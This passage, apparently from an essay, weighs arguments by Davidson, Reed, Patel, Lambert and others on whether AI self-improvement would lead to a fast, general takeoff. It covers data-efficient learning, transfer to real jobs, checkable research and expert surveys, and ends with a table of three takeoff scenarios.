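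These examples show that one algorithm can learn many things. Davidson needs the stronger claim that it can learn each new thing from little data. AlphaZero doesn't show this because, like AlphaGo Zero, it relied on huge numbers of quickly simulated games with exact rules. If every game had taken a month, the same algorithm would still have worked for both chess and Go, but learning either would have taken too long to be useful.

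The Transformer has the same limitation. It works for images and sound when developers have large collections of them to train it on. Davidson says it is unclear how much more efficiently language models learn from data than they used to. His argument doesn't depend on the Transformer being efficient, since he expects AI to invent a better algorithm. But then the Transformer's success in many fields is little evidence of how widely the new algorithm would learn efficiently.

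An algorithm's efficiency at learning could transfer to new subjects less well than its basic ability to learn. A network that treats neighbouring pixels as related can learn from fewer pictures, but this assumption doesn't help it learn contract law. An algorithm that learns software tasks from a few examples might likewise depend on something those tasks have in common, such as quick and unambiguous results.

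People are Davidson's best example because they learn quickly even in fields that played no part in human evolution, which shows that an efficient and general learning algorithm is possible. But human learning evolved in the physical and social world, where feedback is often late and ambiguous, and later proved useful for subjects with clearer feedback, such as mathematics. An algorithm developed in a data centre would have to transfer the other way, from such subjects to the physical and social world.

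Davidson answers that a company could develop an algorithm on mathematics and programming, then measure how well it transfers to World of Warcraft, specialised accounting software, badly designed government computer systems and a few real-world jobs. The company would keep improving the algorithm until it transferred well. Davidson argues that companies should do better than evolution, which did not select human learning for its ability to handle algebra.

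Reed doubts that a closed laboratory could judge a learning algorithm without a varied set of real problems. This is a good objection to a laboratory with no outside contact, but few laboratories would be that isolated, and comparing two algorithms takes far fewer examples than training a model for every job. The few real-world jobs in Davidson's test would still be very important, because if all the other tasks are digital, success on them shows only that the algorithm transfers from one digital task to another. Each real-world trial would also take as long as the job itself.

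### Learning thousands of jobs

Even an efficient learner needs some data about each job. Davidson calculates that if a thousand people in an occupation recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, AI would have about 300 years of experience to learn from. In an interview with Transformer, Reed considered a similar plan for the chip manufacturer TSMC. He suspects that collecting the first data would take months, that the first attempt to use it would fail, and that such delays would add several years to a takeoff. Peter McIntyre, whose company Trajectory Labs builds RL environments, told Transformer that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Davidson could accept this, since he expects AI to have much better methods by then.

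Those methods could turn a delay of years into one of months. Suppose today's methods need 10,000 attempts to learn a certain kind of negotiation, each attempt takes a month, and a company can run 100 at once. Learning then takes 100 months, or more than eight years. An algorithm a thousand times as efficient needs only ten attempts, which take one month if the company can run them together, or ten months if each has to build on the one before. Reed is right that no amount of efficiency helps without any data, but the data from a few attempts may be enough.

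Companies might also refuse to share their data. Many depend on knowing things that competitors don't, and AI suppliers now attract business customers by promising never to train on customers' data. Davidson's main answer is that an AI could learn from one company's data and work only for that company. He admits that companies might not trust a promise of exclusivity, employees might resist being replaced, and legal barriers might cause delay. But he thinks firms in competitive industries will find it hard to hold out once a rival has adopted AI, and he guesses that AI will learn most of the work in those industries within a year of the software intelligence explosion.

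Reed suggests that AI companies could get the data they need by taking over whole industries, for example by putting cameras on workers in their own factories. The companies would still have to build and run those factories.

### How much of AI research is checkable

All of this assumes that AI can first get far ahead at research. In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, Patel (2026) is much more confident than before that it can, and now expects superintelligence by 2030. Progress in mathematics was an important reason. AI solved a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous in the field, in 88 hours, even though there is little evidence that it can ask deep new questions. Patel thinks this weakness matters less in AI research than in mathematics, where researchers want new concepts. AI companies mainly want to know whether a new recipe trains a better model, and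 they can find out by trying it.

One critic replied that choosing a good measure is most of the work. Patel (2026), in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement*, suggested several measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen and how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game. A study he commissioned found that better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. Most of the improvement came from filtering and synthetic data, which machine-learning researchers can work on without expertise in other fields. This supports Davidson's view of the middle phase. It is weaker evidence about jobs in the wider economy, because the study covered only pretraining, and developers use experts mainly at later stages.

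Lambert's essay for Interconnects objects to Patel's first measure because people don't necessarily find a model more useful when it predicts text better. Agents are good at improving a single number, whereas the best researchers make many ideas work together and improve one ability without damaging others. Lambert thinks over 90% of the difficulty of the later stages of training lies in the last 1% to 3% of performance. He also recalls that AutoML, an earlier attempt to automate model design, attracted great excitement while he was a doctoral student but never changed his job.

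Lambert calls the likely result "lossy self-improvement", meaning that AI does improve AI but friction uses up much of the gain. Some of this friction comes from supervision. A researcher may get a great deal from three or four agents, but few people could think of 300 useful tasks a day. Lambert illustrates this with Amdahl's law. If a share s of the work has to happen in sequence and n agents divide the rest, the speed-up is

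1 / (s + (1 − s)/n)

If s is 20%, ten agents make the work 3.6 times as fast, and 10,000 agents make it only about 5 times as fast. Executives also have to decide which projects get scarce computing power.

AI could reduce s, the serial fraction in Amdahl's law, by taking over supervision, and full automation would remove the human supervisor entirely. Amdahl's law is therefore a better argument about the next few years than about what happens after AI has replaced human researchers. However, Lambert expects AI supervisors to run into the same difficulty, and experiments would still take time. In September, he still called his position moderate (Lambert 2026, *Where I stand on RSI*). He attributed some of the alarm at leading laboratories to a culture that was already anxious before thousands of agents started working there.

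In *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Salvaggio (2026) cites a more direct test. Agents received research questions from unpublished papers submitted to a major conference, and the papers' authors graded the agents' work. The agents could build the necessary code, but they kept following approaches that had obviously failed. *TasteVal*'s results are consistent with this: Claude Opus 5.0 learned about half as efficiently when it couldn't see its score. AI research seems partly checkable. This supports Davidson's argument more than it would if he were discussing law or medicine, but probably less than Patel's comparison with mathematics suggests.

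### What AI researchers expect

Surveys can't settle the dispute, partly because their questions are broader. For *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence*, Müller and Bostrom (2016) surveyed four groups of experts in 2012 and 2013. The median respondent gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by about 2040 to 2050, and respondents expected superintelligence less than 30 years after that. This allows for a takeoff lasting decades, which Bostrom would call slow.

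For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 people in August and September 2025. Twenty named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent AI risks, and 17 described a path on which AI masters programming first and then research. Academics were more doubtful about explosive growth than researchers at leading companies were.

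The sample is small and probably not typical. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and only about one in seven took part. They found seven of the participants through papers on subjects such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through personal contacts and recommendations. Their definition of an intelligence explosion also combined AI building better AI "faster and better than the last time", exponential growth, and a process that eventually no longer needs people. Someone could expect steady exponential growth without expecting each step to be faster than the last. The definition also doesn't cover data or whether the improvement would extend beyond AI research.

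Seventeen participants expected companies to keep more of their best research and programming models for their own use or for governments, often citing the advantage over competitors and the shortage of computing power. If Reed is right, this would have a serious drawback, because models that stay inside the company don't learn from the outside world.

### Three kinds of takeoff

Together, these arguments lead to three scenarios. The table shows what each would look like two or three years after AI first matches human researchers.

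| | Fast and general | Fast in checkable work only | Gradual, through deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI research | Far beyond human level | Far beyond human level | Improving, with people or real-world data still setting much of the pace |
| Mathematics and programming | Far beyond human level | Far beyond human level | Probably beyond human level |
| Most other jobs | AI can do most work in competitive industries | People are still better at many of them | AI improves one industry at a time |
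| Data needed for a new job | A few examples | A large new collection | Long use in that job |

Davidson expects the fast and general scenario, but his account includes the checkable one as an earlier stage. He thinks AI may improve much more slowly at jobs far from AI research during the software intelligence explosion. He expects this stage to end within about a year in competitive industries, because by then AI will learn efficiently.

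Reed's essay implies that a closed laboratory can get no further than the checkable scenario. If research itself needs more real-world experience than the laboratory has, as he told Transformer, even that scenario would arrive slowly. He expects general ability to come later, through deployment. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect change to be gradual, taking decades, even if AI methods improve very fast. Lambert predicts rapid progress on well-defined tasks but no fast takeoff, which is closest to the gradual scenario.

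AI could remain much better at tasks with checkable results than at other work for years. *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation* describes a period in the late 2020s and early 2030s in which AI vastly exceeds people at mathematics but is worse than them at most office jobs, and the world economy grows by less than 10% a year. Such a period could still be dangerous, because breaking into a computer also has a clear test of success.

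Forecasters disagree more about how likely an intelligence explosion is than about whether it is possible. Patel (2026), in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, reports that Kokotajlo sees a more than 50% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029. The AI researcher Ege Erdil puts the chance at about 20%, and his median date for full automation is 2040.

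Erdil also predicts that by next year AI will be able to beat any video game on Steam and control robots that fold laundry at roughly human speed. In 2025 Patel noted that robot developers had to gather data in a thousand homes to teach this kind of task, although people can learn to operate the same robots by remote control with very little training. A laundry-folding robot would be good evidence for Davidson if it learned mostly in simulation and needed only a few real demonstrations, but would fit Reed's account better if it needed data from another thousand homes.
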